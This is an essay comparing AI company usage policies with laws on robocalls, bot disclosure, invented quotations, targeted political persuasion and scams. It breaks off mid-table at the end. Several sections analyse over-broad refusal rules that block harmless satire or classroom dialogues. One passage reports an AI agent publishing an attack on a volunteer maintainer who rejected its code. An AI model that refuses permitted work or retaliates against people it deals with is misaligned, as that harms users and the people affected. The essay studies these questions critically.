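The FCC confirmed in 2024 that existing restrictions on robocalls apply to AI-generated voices, but it didn't prohibit all such voices, as the legal news service JD Supra explains. The headline of the FCC's news release (2024) overstates the ruling by announcing that the agency had made these voices illegal in robocalls. The release also mentions scammers who use them for extortion. Telemarketers can still use an AI-generated voice if the person called has agreed in writing beforehand, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms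 TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024). The restrictions apply even if a live agent controls the voice during the call to make it seem that the agent is speaking.

The law therefore requires consent when a machine plays or produces the speech, whether or not the call uses AI or deceives anyone. A recording of a real actor needs consent, and so does a synthetic voice disclosed as synthetic, but a live human caller can read out the same words without meeting this requirement. The rule is origin-based in a broad sense, with a sensible rationale about effects, since machines can call far more people than a room of workers can. It protects people from unwanted calls better than from misleading ones, because someone who has consented to calls may still not realise that the voice is artificial.

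In August 2024, the FCC proposed new disclosures for AI-generated calls, both when callers ask for consent and during the calls themselves, and took comments until late October, according to *FCC Sets October Comment Deadlines on NPRM for AI-Generated Calls and Texts* (2024). EPIC, an American privacy group, supported special rules for some AI calls, including explicit consent where a caller clones a particular person's voice. But it accepted that the risk varies, because many calls with artificial voices only remind people of a medical appointment. Listeners who don't reply to a reminder have little reason to care whether a person or a machine is speaking.

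Two years later, the Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked the FCC to loosen its rules and let political organisations make unsolicited calls to mobile phones with artificial or prerecorded voices before the November 2026 elections. According to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026), the group argued that this would help campaigns reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". Laws against deceiving and intimidating voters would have stayed in place, but a voter would have had to recognise the deception first. EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026) reported that when comments closed in October, an FCC spokesperson said the agency had no plans to issue an order.

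Anthropic's rule is narrower than the FCC's and targets deception more directly. It forbids large-scale automated calls or messages to voters or officials that "conceal their artificial origin". A campaign could comply by disclosing that the voice is AI, without asking for consent, although separate rules would still forbid false claims about the election.

### State laws on bots

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, resembles Google's clauses. It forbids using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity, but only if the purpose is to deceive the person about the content of the communication in order to sell something or influence a vote. Using a bot that pretends to be human for companionship or mischief doesn't break the law. Prosecutors also have to show the operator's intent, which is difficult when the operator can say that a human name like Kevin was only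 meant to be friendly.

Later laws rely less on intent. Utah's 2024 law required many businesses to disclose their use of generative AI when a customer asked, and required people in licensed occupations, such as doctors, to disclose it without being asked. Utah narrowed both duties in 2025, so the customer's request now has to be clear and unambiguous, and people in licensed occupations have to volunteer the information only in high-risk interactions, such as those involving medical or financial advice. Maine's 2025 law covers chatbots in trade that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking they are human. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires operators of companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, to give a clear notice if a reasonable person would be misled in this way. Users known to be minors must also get reminders at least every three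 hours during long conversations.

Disclosure on request has almost no downside. Someone who sincerely asks whether they are talking to a machine should always get a true answer, whatever name or personality the company has chosen. But people who suspect nothing don't ask, and a convincing voice misleads them most. The reasonable-person test protects them better. It also spares a user who has asked an assistant to play a sea captain from repeated reminders that the captain is software. Article 50 of the EU AI Act makes a comparable exception where the use of AI is obvious.

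Agents, meaning assistants that act on a user's behalf through email and other software, make it harder to distinguish a draft that a person signs from a conversation with an AI. Suppose a tenant asks an agent to get a broken boiler fixed. If the agent drafts an email that the tenant reads and sends, the landlord is still dealing with the tenant. But if it then spends a week negotiating in the tenant's name, the landlord is dealing with the agent and mistakes it for the tenant. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* forbids agents to impersonate people without their consent, but here the tenant has consented. The company's rule that consumer-facing agents must identify themselves to the outside users they talk to better addresses the landlord's mistake. The agent should say that it is an AI writing for the tenant, and the tenant should remain answerable for what it agrees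 to.

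## Invented quotations: the rule in Claude's system prompt

Anthropic's system prompt for Claude's own apps includes a rule about made-up quotations. The people in them usually haven't agreed to being quoted this way, unlike a tenant who lets an agent negotiate with the landlord.

Anthropic's *System Prompts* includes the prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, dated 16 April 2026. In it, Anthropic welcomes creative writing about fictional characters but says that Claude "avoids writing content involving real, named public figures". Anthropic then says that Claude "avoids writing persuasive content that attributes fictional quotes to real public figures". These are easiest to treat as two rules, a public-figure rule and a quotation rule.

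The public-figure rule depends on whom the writing is about. The quotation rule applies only if the writing is also meant to persuade and contains an invented quotation. Neither rule mentions whether anyone would believe the writing or be harmed by it.

Some of the wording is loose. Read literally, "content" would include a biography or a news summary, but Anthropic tells Claude in the same prompt that it can discuss almost any topic factually, so the rule must mean creative content. The word "named" allows a sketch about an unnamed president that every reader would recognise. "Avoids" is softer than "NEVER", which Anthropic uses for sexual content involving children, so Claude seems to have some room for judgement.

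Anthropic doesn't define "public figures" either. Authors Alliance's *Guide to Writing About Real People* (2024), a handbook for nonfiction writers, divides them into all-purpose, limited-purpose and involuntary public figures, and treats public officials separately. Someone who is briefly famous for surviving a plane crash could count as public or private under Anthropic's rule. Under American libel law, public figures must prove more than private people to win a case, whereas Anthropic's rule protects only public figures. That makes sense if the aim is to keep false claims out of public debate, but less sense if it is to protect the person quoted, because a private person has fewer ways to answer a lie.

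The public-figure rule is origin-based by the substitution test, since human comedy writers make a living from sketches about politicians. The quotation rule mostly isn't, because a careful human copywriter should also refuse to put a fake endorsement in an advertisement. The quotation rule treats AI differently only for jokes in persuasive material, such as a gym poster on which Napoleon regrets skipping leg day.

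### How long the rule has lasted

Both sentences were already on Anthropic's page of published prompts in September 2025, and Anthropic used them again for Claude Opus 4.5. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 system prompts* (2026) joined them into one sentence without changing the substance. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 system prompts* (2026), from September, added only an aside that separate copyright instructions cover drawings of fictional characters.

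Anthropic revised the prompts for two older models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 5, on 9 November, the date of its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). It kept the sentence in both (Anthropic, *Claude Opus 4.6 system prompts*, 2026; Anthropic, *Claude Opus 5 system prompts*, 2026).

Anthropic doesn't give a reason for the rule in any of these prompts. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) compares system prompts to warning signs, which often exist because somebody once did something very stupid. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) reads some instructions as "hot fixes" for habits that training didn't remove. The rule on invented quotations has lasted through at least six models, so it looks more like a settled policy than a quick repair. Anthropic has dropped other rules about subject matter. In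 May 2025 it listed "election material" among the kinds of malicious code that Claude wouldn't write, next to ransomware and viruses, but that item is missing from the similar list for Opus 4.7.

The rule also has a narrow reach. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, notes that the published prompts are for Claude's consumer apps and that Anthropic leaves important parts unpublished. Companies that build their own products on Claude can omit the rule, and the usage policy's exemption for disclosed satire covers them too. In the apps, the rule therefore discourages sketches that the usage policy allows. This suggests that Anthropic is being cautious with a general audience rather than ruling out AI-written satire altogether.

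In the Opus 5 prompt, the rule now comes shortly after a default that conflicts with it. Anthropic tells Claude to decline only when helping would create "a concrete, specific risk of serious harm", and adds that playful or edgy requests don't meet that bar. (The Opus 4.6 prompt from the same day has no such default.) Under the default, Claude should help with a silly sketch about a real senator, but the public-figure rule discourages it. The rule may be an exception to the default, or "avoids" may mean only that Claude prefers an invented senator and can use the real one if the user wants. Anthropic doesn't specify which it means.

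### Six requests for words nobody said

The table compares the rule with a judgement based on likely harm.

| Request | Anthropic's rule, read literally | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|
| Satirical sketch about a named senator | Avoid | Write it |
| Campaign leaflet with a made-up quotation from the senator | Avoid | Leave out the quotation |
| Classroom dialogue with Abraham Lincoln | Avoid | Write it, marked as imagined |
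| Draft quotation for a famous chief executive to approve | Avoid | Write it as a draft |
| Close paraphrase of the senator, in quotation marks | Unclear | Depends on whether the meaning changes |
| Fake news report quoting an invented health official | Doesn't apply | Decline |

The leaflet is the only request on which the two clearly agree. Some voters who read that the senator promised to close the county hospital will believe it, and the senator may not have time to deny it before the vote. Claude can still help with a leaflet that attacks the senator's real votes and words.

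The public-figure rule harms the sketch most. Claude could offer to write about an invented senator instead, but a joke about how a particular real senator dodges questions doesn't work with an invented one.

The same rule covers the Lincoln dialogue, because Lincoln was a real, named public figure and Anthropic makes no exception for the dead. Yet teachers have long used imagined conversations, and Plato wrote many lines for Socrates. The main risk is that a pupil later quotes one of the lines as Lincoln's own, which a heading and a sentence from the teacher would mostly prevent.

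Drafting the chief executive's quotation is ordinary office work. A press officer writes it, and the executive approves it or asks for changes. As with other ghostwriting, approval makes the words the executive's own. But nobody has said the words when Claude writes them, and a press release is meant to persuade, so the quotation rule, read literally, covers the quotation. Claude can't check that anyone will ask the executive, but it can put "for approval" above the draft, and it should decline if the user mentions that the executive will never see it.

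Neither rule blocks the last request. Suppose a user wants a realistic news report in which Dr Maria Kellner of the county health department warns that the tap water is poisonous. If Dr Kellner doesn't exist, she isn't a real public figure, and Claude is "happy to write" about fictional characters. Readers who have never heard of her will still stop drinking the water. Claude should refuse anyway, and Anthropic's usage policy separately forbids fake personas that mislead people. The quotation rule also doesn't cover a false confession attributed to the user's neighbour, who isn't a public figure.

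Claude's users may well ask for more leaflets than Lincolns, so these six requests show where the rule goes wrong but not how often.

### What a court asked about altered quotations

The paraphrase is harder to judge, and the most useful guidance on it long predates chatbots. In 1983 *The New Yorker* published Janet Malcolm's profile of Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst who had lost his job at the Sigmund Freud Archives. Masson sued for libel, claiming that Malcolm had invented or altered several quotations, including one in which he called himself an "intellectual gigolo". Malcolm had taped more than forty hours of interviews with him, and those words weren't on the tapes.

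As a public figure, Masson had to show that Malcolm knew the quotations were false or recklessly ignored the possibility. He argued that any deliberate change beyond correcting grammar should count as a knowing falsehood. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the US Supreme Court disagreed, partly because a reporter who works from notes can hardly avoid changing some words. It also rejected the lower court's much looser test, which let a writer put quotation marks around any rational interpretation of what someone had said. The Court held that a deliberate alteration counts as a knowing falsehood only if it materially changes the meaning.

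In one of the disputed passages, Masson explains why he changed his middle name. On tape he said he "just liked it", but Malcolm quoted him as saying "it sounded better". The Court saw no material difference. It thought a jury could find one in the other five passages, including the gigolo line, and sent the case back. A jury found for Malcolm in 1994.

The Court also described two ways a false quotation can injure the person quoted. It may assert something untrue about them, as when a writer makes someone admit to a crime. It may also make them look bad through its tone or by suggesting they would say such a thing, even if every fact in it is correct. For example, a boastful quotation can damage a modest person.

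The standard is origin-neutral because it doesn't depend on the tool used. If the user supplies a transcript, an assistant can sensibly apply the standard to the paraphrase by comparing its meaning with what the senator said. The assistant can also be stricter than the Court, with almost no loss, by keeping quotation marks for the senator's exact words and reporting the rest in indirect speech.

The standard also explains why the sketch and the Lincoln dialogue are mostly harmless. The Court recognised that quotation marks don't always indicate exact words, for instance in historical fiction or a docudrama. A federal appeals court reasoned similarly in *Inna Khodorkovskaya v. Jacquelyn Gay*, a case about *Kleptocracy*, a play that ran in Washington in 2019. The play showed a real woman, Inna Khodorkovskaya, as a prostitute and murderer, which are far worse accusations than most political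 sketches contain. Chief Judge Srinivasan agreed with the trial court that no reasonable member of the audience would take this as a factual claim about her.

Libel law isn't enough, though, because it protects the reputation of the person quoted. Lincoln can't sue, Dr Kellner doesn't exist, and a flattering quotation may injure nobody's reputation. Futurism found an AI-written article that quoted Reuben Binns, a real AI researcher at Oxford, and placed him at Cambridge. Binns had never said the words, but didn't necessarily disagree with them. He would have a weak libel case, yet readers thought they were getting an expert's opinion when no expert had given one. An assistant's rule should therefore keep the Court's question about meaning, and widen its question about injury to include readers as well as the person quoted.

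### Quotations that a model invents by mistake

In all six requests, the user knows that the quotation isn't the speaker's exact words. Many of the best-known incidents instead began when a language model produced a false quotation and somebody believed it.

In August 2024 the film company Lionsgate released a trailer for Francis Ford Coppola's *Megalopolis* that quoted famous critics attacking his earlier films, to suggest that critics had been wrong about him before. The critic Bilge Ebiri reported in Vulture that the quotations didn't appear in the reviews, and Pauline Kael, whom the trailer quoted against *The Godfather*, had praised the film. Lionsgate withdrew the trailer and apologised. Variety reported that AI had generated the quotations and that a marketing consultant had failed to check them.

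The trailer was persuasive content that attributed fictional quotations to real public figures, which is almost word for word what Anthropic's rule describes. But the rule might not have stopped it. If the consultant asked an assistant for bad reviews of *The Godfather*, that was a research question, and the assistant had no reason to decline it.

In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica retracted an article because it contained AI-generated quotations attributed to Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain popular charting software. The article was about an AI agent that had published an attack on Shambaugh after he rejected its code. The reporter, who was ill at the time, said he had wanted exact quotations from Shambaugh's blog but ended up with ChatGPT's paraphrases. Shambaugh's actual words were easy to find on his blog, and the paraphrases became false quotations only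 when someone put them in quotation marks.

A lawyer at the American firm Thompson Coburn (2026) describes finding an invented quotation attributed to him on a clickbait site. His partners got it removed. The site later published another invented quotation, closer to what he had written, and refused to remove it until he invoked his rights under British data protection law. He points out that people without a law firm's help may not be able to get such quotations removed.

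Glide Publishing Platform's *The truth about AI writing. You can't make it up* (2026) discusses a new book about AI and the future of the media that contained "synthetic quotes". EFF, an American digital rights group, describes a less certain case. Wired and Business Insider removed articles by one freelance journalist after the trade publication Press Gazette couldn't verify people named in them, which raised the suspicion that AI had invented those people.

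Deliberate fabrication may not be rare, since a reporter who trusted a chatbot has more reason to explain what happened than a forger does. But a rule about which requests to decline can't prevent the accidental cases. For those, an assistant needs a rule to put quotation marks only around words it can find in a source, and to admit when it has no source. The leaked Claude 4 search instructions that Willison reprinted come close to this by telling Claude to leave out a doubtful source "rather than making up an attribution".

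A human researcher has the same duty, so that rule doesn't depend on AI involvement either. But an editor who receives a quotation has good reason to check it more carefully if it came from a language model. A model can produce a fluent line and attribute it to Kael without having any review in front of it, whereas a researcher has usually copied the line from somewhere, perhaps badly.

### Is a proxy rule worth having for text?

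Anthropic could defend its rule on deliberate inventions as a proxy. Readers of a short written quotation have no visible sign that it is fake, whereas viewers of a doctored video can at least look for a strange shadow or a repeated movement.

An invented quotation is also easy to detach from its context. The audience of *Kleptocracy* was sitting in a theatre, but someone who sees one line of a sketch on a phone has no such sign that it is fiction. Snopes, a fact-checking site, has traced many quotations that spread under the wrong name, including a saying about power that Voltaire never wrote and remarks in which the media owner Rupert Murdoch supposedly admitted that Fox News cared about ratings and not facts. Claude can't predict whether a user will post the whole sketch or only its most believable line, but it can easily recognize a senator's name.

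The same examples count against the rule. Snopes checked both before ChatGPT existed, and anyone can make up a quotation in seconds without AI, whereas a realistic nude or a cloned voice used to take skill and time. Claude therefore prevents much less by refusing to invent a line for the senator than by refusing to help make a fake nude of a classmate. Claude could still help a forger by imitating the senator's way of speaking, or by writing a different false quotation for every street in the district. Those are good reasons to refuse the leaflet, but they don't do much to justify refusing the sketch.

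Format would be a better proxy. An assistant could decline to put an invented quotation into anything that presents it as real, such as a news report, press statement, leaflet or film trailer, unless the supposed speaker is going to approve it. These formats are nearly as easy to recognise as a famous name. The rule would block the Dr Kellner quotation and the neighbour's false confession but allow the sketch and the history lesson.

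The rule would not stop someone from asking for a line of dialogue on its own and later pasting it into a leaflet. The assistant can make the line less useful for that by making it obviously fictional. For example, few people will quote Lincoln's words as history if he is complaining about the classroom wifi.

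## Political messages, users' own text and later use in OpenAI's Model Spec

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec bars the company's models from producing content "specifically designed to manipulate the political views of specific individuals or demographic groups". One of its examples is a letter to convince 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans. The rule can apply to a leaflet even if every quotation in it is genuine. It is a "root" rule, so neither users nor the companies that build products on the models can switch it off.

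The assistant may still write political persuasion for a broad audience, so it should write a speech on why Candidate X is the best choice if a user asks for one. The rule therefore depends on the text's intended audience, regardless of its politics.

### Persuasion for a chosen audience

The word "manipulate" suggests a rule against dishonest or exploitative methods, and some of the examples fit that. In one, a user wants a letter that exploits his neighbour John's insecurities to turn John against the mayor. A decent human ghostwriter should refuse that too, so by the substitution test this part of the rule doesn't depend on whether AI wrote the letter.

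The request for the letter to 32-year-old Black men specifies only an age, a race and a sex, with no mention of a lie or a weakness to exploit. Political consultants lawfully write such letters all the time, so the rule here depends on the fact that AI wrote the letter. Another example is a request for posts that stir up young British people against the government by emphasising their economic anxieties. A candidate who talks about rent to people who can't afford it is doing much the same thing, although the request sounds sinister.

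In the strangest example, a user asks how to turn "Indian voters" against their government. Those voters are an entire electorate, as is the audience of a speech for Candidate X. The main difference is that the first user names the audience. If naming the audience triggers the rule, the rule is a proxy that is easy to apply and easy to avoid. A campaign could avoid it by asking for ten general speeches and sending pensioners the one that suits them best, while a nurse who asks for help explaining to other nurses why they should vote for a hospital levy risks a refusal.

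*SpecEval* (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored lower on avoiding political manipulation than its 79 percent average across the Spec. The lower score may partly reflect how hard it is to decide what counts as political manipulation.

OpenAI applies its rule against tailored political persuasion even to people who ask to be persuaded. In one example, a 41-year-old father of two daughters says he is thinking of voting for Candidate X and asks the assistant to change his mind. The assistant should give him information relevant to his interests and general arguments for the other candidate, but it should not tailor its persuasion to him. Otherwise, anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

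That is a good reason, since the assistant can't check who is typing. But the rule denies the father something any friend could give him. The recommended answer also comes close to tailoring, because it covers AI policy and then the concerns of a parent with young daughters before the general case. The assistant may tell him which facts bear on his daughters' future but not that Candidate X would be bad for them, and he might not notice the difference.

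### Does AI's persuasive power justify the rule?

OpenAI says the ban is a precaution while its models' "persuasion capabilities advance", and that it is looking for ways to allow more political content. This reason is about effects, but only the effects of AI, so it doesn't apply to human consultants.

This reason supports the rule only if AI-written arguments change people's minds and tailoring makes them more effective or more harmful. The AI-written arguments in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment on author labels clearly moved people's views, which is good evidence that such arguments change minds. But that result counts equally against the general speech for Candidate X, which OpenAI allows. The experiment also used policy questions on which many people probably hold weaker views than they do on abortion or a president.

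The experiment compared labels, so it can't show whether tailoring adds anything. A direct test would give some people a letter written for someone like them and others a letter written for someone quite different, then repeat the comparison with letters by professional consultants. If the tailored letters did no better, the rule would be blocking nurses and fathers with little benefit. If AI's tailored letters did much better than the consultants', OpenAI's caution would look sensible.

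Two other arguments for the rule don't depend on how persuasive each letter is. One is the volume an assistant can produce. The other is that when every voter gets a different letter, reporters and opponents can't easily see what a candidate has promised. A senator could promise the same water to both the farmers and the town. Human campaigns can do this too, but the labour limits how finely they divide the electorate.

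Another possible rationale is human agency, one of the five values in the October 2026 Spec. Newsroom America describes it as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Playing on John's insecurities is wrong by that standard even if the letter fails. The standard also favours helping the father, because he is trying to test his own beliefs. Mowshowitz found that the new version left the Spec's "red lines" unchanged, including a commitment not to let anyone use the models for targeted or scaled manipulation.

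### Speeches and mass emails

OpenAI's usage policies separately ban political campaigning, and the ban depends mostly on scale. According to OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, it covers producing or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A campaign may use the models to summarise polls, plan events and draft a speech that a person will deliver. It may not use them for campaign emails, robocalls or public chatbots, or to work out which voter should get which message. The ban also covers messages for particular groups of voters, even if a human reviews each one before it is sent.

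OpenAI justifies the rule by saying that the public, civil society and governments need "more time to adapt to AI". The rule is clearly origin-based, since a group of volunteers may write and send the same emails. OpenAI's reason would no longer apply once society had adapted, but OpenAI doesn't explain how anyone would know when that had happened.

One reason to allow speeches but not mass emails is that a candidate has to deliver a speech in person, to people who can object, and can only be in one town hall at a time. Human review limits mass emails much less, because one staff member can approve several hundred in a morning.

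The two political rules cover different cases. A single manipulative letter to John breaks the Spec's rule but isn't campaigning at scale. The Spec allows a general appeal to every voter in a state because its audience is broad, but a campaign that emails the appeal breaks the usage policies. The email could have the same text as a permitted speech, so a model given only a request for the text can't enforce the ban on emailing it.

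### Text that the user supplies

The Spec also makes an exception for text the user provides. The assistant may translate, paraphrase, summarise, classify, format or correct such text even if it shouldn't write the same thing from scratch. It must not add disallowed material, fill in missing parts or refine dangerous details. The exception doesn't cover sexual content involving minors.

The rule depends on whether the user supplied the text, even if someone else wrote it, as with a stranger's leaflet or another chatbot's output. OpenAI reasons that someone who already has a text gains little from having it transformed, and that many simpler tools can translate it or check its spelling. Who supplied the text is therefore a proxy for the effect of transforming it. A human secretary could also reasonably agree to tidy up text that he would refuse to compose, so the rule isn't based on the fact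 that AI made the output.

The reason holds well for dangerous information. Someone who already has a complete recipe for methamphetamine learns nothing when the assistant puts its headings in bold. The exception also allows much useful work. A moderator may need help sorting thousands of hateful posts, and a historian may need a translation of an old propaganda leaflet. It would also be silly to refuse the user in one of OpenAI's examples, who wants to know how to ask in German whether weed is legal and where to get it.

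The argument that users already have access to the text they supply is weaker when the harm depends on other people reading it. A hateful leaflet in Dutch does little damage in Poland until someone translates it for people who couldn't read it before. Similarly, correcting the grammar of a fake bank email gives the sender no new information, but it removes mistakes that might have warned the customer.

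In one of OpenAI's own examples, a user uploads an alumni directory as a PDF and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. OpenAI says the assistant should make it. Most people who ask for this are probably organising a reunion, but someone could also use the spreadsheet to send a thousand fraudulent text messages. The user already had every phone number, and the assistant adds the ability to use them all at once.

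The exception also weakens the rule on political persuasion, because the Spec classes targeted political content with the "restricted" material that the exception covers. On a literal reading, the assistant should refuse to write the letter to 32-year-old Black men but may correct or paraphrase a user's draft of it. Making the draft more convincing would probably not be allowed, since the assistant would have to add something. But a user can type a clumsy draft in two minutes and ask for a fluent paraphrase. If the worry is that models write persuasively, that paraphrase provides much of the help the rule was meant to prevent.

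The exception doesn't override the Spec's other rules, so the assistant should refuse a user who admits that the bank email is fake. It also covers only information, so an agent may not carry out a forbidden action just because the user calls the task a translation.

A better test would also depend on who will read the result. Someone who asks what a threatening letter means wants to understand it, while someone who wants the same letter in fluent Polish, addressed to a named tenant, is about to send it. A human translator would see the difference and might work for the tenant but not for the sender. The assistant can often see it too, because people tend to mention why they need a translation. When they don't, it is fair for the assistant to help because other translation tools are easily available. That reason is weaker when a user wants forty rewordings of one advertisement, each different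 enough to get past a spam filter.

### Harm that depends on later use

OpenAI's usage policies prohibit scams and spam, but the October 2025 Spec doesn't cover all of them. OpenAI says such violations are hard to address through the model's behaviour because they concern "how content is used after it is generated". It addresses them mainly at the system level, which includes monitoring and blocking as well as the model.

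A shy man might send the message "It was lovely to meet you on Saturday. Is this still your number?" to one person, and a romance scammer might send it to ten thousand. The words themselves are harmless, and a careful human ghostwriter would write them for either client. Someone applying an effects-based rule would judge the scam correctly only if they knew about the other 9,999 recipients.

The Spec also says that the assistant should usually assume the best when a user's intent is unclear, and should never ask about intent in order to decide whether to help. That is reasonable, because honest users would find the question insulting and scammers would lie. But it means that the assistant judges likely harm from what the user reveals, so it refuses only those scammers who carelessly reveal their intent and helps the rest.

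OpenAI can catch some of the careful ones later. Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned accounts linked to romance scammers, Chinese law enforcement and influence operations, including a smear campaign against Japan's first woman prime minister. Some users had posed as a dating agency, law firms or American officials, and had combined ChatGPT with other tools such as social media accounts. This pattern is much easier to see across many conversations and outside services than in one request for a friendly letter. But the bans don't show how many accounts OpenAI missed.

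OpenAI once collected more of this context in advance. In February 2021, according to the changelog in its usage policies, it clarified that tweet and Instagram generators weren't allowed. That rule would have blocked a florist's app as well as a bot farm. Developers also had to submit their applications for review. In October 2022 OpenAI moved to an "outcomes-based approach" and let developers launch without waiting for approval. Two weeks later it dropped the registration requirement and turned to automated and manual monitoring.

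The florist gained from this. But someone has to observe outcomes to judge them, and a reviewer who knows what an application is for has information that a model answering one of its requests may lack. OpenAI has since brought approval back for a few uses. Under policies that took effect on 20 November 2026, national security and law enforcement uses require its approval, as do services that give third parties direct access to its models. Such review is practical for a few hundred partners, but not for everyone who wants help with a text message.

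### Can explicit rules make up for missing context?

In its March 2026 essay on the Spec, OpenAI argues that explicit policies can compensate for two weaknesses in a model. Some policies help a model that isn't clever enough to work out the right behaviour. For example, an older version of the Spec told models to show their working on difficult calculations, which newer models learn to do in training. OpenAI expects to need fewer policies of this kind. Other policies help a model that can't see the user's situation or what will happen to the output.

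Some proxy rules will still be needed as models improve, because they make up for missing information as well as poor judgement. Even a very capable model can't tell from one polite message how many people will receive it.

A specific rule still doesn't tell the assistant how the text will be used, though, so it only settles in advance which mistake the assistant will make. Under the rule on targeted politics, the assistant refuses the nurse as well as the manipulator, while under the approach to scams it helps the scammer as well as the shy man. OpenAI doesn't explain this difference. The most likely explanation is that a request for a targeted message usually names the target, so the assistant can recognize it, whereas the first line of a romance scam looks like any other friendly message. If so, what a model refuses depends partly on which harms it can recognize from the request, which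 aren't always the most serious ones.

How much an assistant can see is also changing. According to Newsroom America, the October 2026 Spec has new guidance on how a model should use past conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people want. If those records show that a user has had the model write the same affectionate greeting to thirty widows, the model has good reason to stop. Mowshowitz describes the guidance mostly as advice on adapting to a user without overgeneralising or revealing private information, so it may improve convenience more than it helps catch scams.

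An assistant that only drafts an email doesn't know who will receive it, but an agent that sends the email has the list of recipients. Much of what used to happen after generation now happens during the task. The excuse that scams depend on later use is therefore much weaker for an agent with thirty widows on its list than for a chatbot. Under the new Spec, models should treat the side effects of their actions as real unless someone explicitly instructs otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. The new Spec also lowers the guidance on controlling side effects from a root rule to one that users can override. Mowshowitz regrets this change, although it may make little practical difference.

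### How the companies' terms compare

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the November 2025 terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. All five had rules against illegal activity, incitement to violence or hatred, harm to children and abuse of the platform. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had rules on misinformation or on undermining democratic processes. So the companies mostly agree on harms that people can also cause without AI, but differ more over politics.

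Companies with shorter or differently organised policies may look more permissive than they are in these results, because the researchers began with Anthropic's terms, which were the most detailed, and took their categories from Anthropic and OpenAI. A blank in their summary table doesn't mean that a company allows something. The table gives DeepSeek no rule against fraud, for instance, but the researchers found some language about fraud, deception or scams at all five companies.

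Davidson and colleagues sorted the clauses by subject, which doesn't show whether a clause is origin-based. The table below gives the trigger and rationale for a selection of clauses, and its last column applies the substitution test. The trigger comes from the clause's wording or its published description. The rationale is the company's stated reason or, where it gives none, an inference from the wording or the heading above the clause. The OpenAI rows use the October 2025 Spec and the current usage policies, and the xAI row uses the company's November 2025 terms.

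| Clause | Trigger | Rationale | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: no targeted political manipulation | The text is for a particular person or group | Caution as models become more persuasive | Origin-based, except for exploitative methods |
| OpenAI: no campaign messaging at scale | Scale or automated sending | Time to adapt to AI | Origin-based |
| OpenAI: may transform a user's text | The user supplied the text | Little added harm | Proxy, not origin-based |
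| OpenAI: no scams or spam | Deceptive or unwanted use | People should make their own decisions (inferred) | Effects-based |
| OpenAI: no high-stakes automation without human review | An automated step that affects someone's rights or safety | Protecting access to important services (inferred) | Origin-based |
| OpenAI: no AI tools for licensed advice without a professional | Tailored advice that requires a licence | Safety (inferred) | Effects-based |
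| Anthropic: no mass automated messages to voters that hide their artificial origin | Scale and concealment | Preventing deception (inferred) | Origin-based |
| Google: no claims that AI content is solely human work | AI authorship and intent to deceive | Preventing deception | Origin-based |
| xAI: no fraud | Fraud | Preventing harm to victims (inferred) | Effects-based |

Other people could sort some of these clauses differently. The clause on licensed advice mentions AI tools, so it looks origin-based, but a person without a licence mustn't practise law or medicine either. The clause on human review looks like ordinary caution, yet a human housing officer can often turn down an application without a second person checking it. The officer's accountability may justify the difference. Davidson and colleagues found requirements for high-stakes uses at every company except DeepSeek, so this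 is one of the most widely shared rules that treat AI differently from people.

Most of the origin-based clauses in the table concern either the number of messages a machine can send or the lack of a person responsible for them. None bans a kind of writing outright, and a campaign can comply with several by having a person deliver the speech or review the decision.

Contracts also assign responsibility for whatever the model's own rules miss. For *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), pairs of annotators answered 59 questions about the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek, Microsoft's Copilot and Mistral's Le Chat. The terms make users solely responsible for ensuring that outputs meet the provider's standards, although users get no information about how the model works and no control over it. The researchers argue that consumers therefore have duties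 they can't fulfil.

That criticism applies to some outputs but not others. Someone who sends a friendly message to ten thousand strangers knows its purpose and the company may not, so the sender should be responsible for it. But a user who asks for a summary and gets a made-up quotation attributed to a real scientist had no part in making it up. The company chose how to train the model and can test how often it makes up quotations, so it makes little sense for the contract to put all the blame on the user.

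## What a model learns when trained on each kind of rule

A company teaches a model its rules largely with examples of requests and good responses. The examples can't cover every situation, so the model has to generalise to the ones they leave out. It may have learned a different rule from the one the company intended, one that fits the examples just as well.

### Eight requests that fit more than one rule

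Suppose a company wants its assistant to refuse requests that are likely to do serious harm, and trains it on these eight.

| Request | Names a real person? | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic news report in which a senator confesses to taking bribes | Yes | Refuse |
| Email from a bank's chief executive asking customers for their passwords | Yes | Refuse |
| Forged letter in which a teacher insults her pupils | Yes | Refuse |
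| False warning from the county health officer that the tap water is poisonous | Yes | Refuse |
| Limerick about a goose | No | Help |
| Dialogue between two invented detectives | No | Help |
| Instructions for descaling a kettle | No | Help |
| Speech for the villain in a school play | No | Help |

The rules "refuse harm" and "refuse real people" both get all eight right. A model that had learned either one would have a perfect score, and the score wouldn't show which one it had learned.

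A request can be harmful or harmless, and can name a real person or not, which makes four types. The examples cover only two of them, harmful requests that name someone and harmless ones that don't. Since the model could either refuse or answer each of the other two types, four rules fit the examples. It could learn to refuse a request when it is harmful, when it names a real person, only when both are true, or when either is true. Eighty thousand more examples of the same two types would still fit all four rules.

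Four new requests separate them.

| New request | Refuse harm | Refuse real people | Refuse only if both | Refuse if either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
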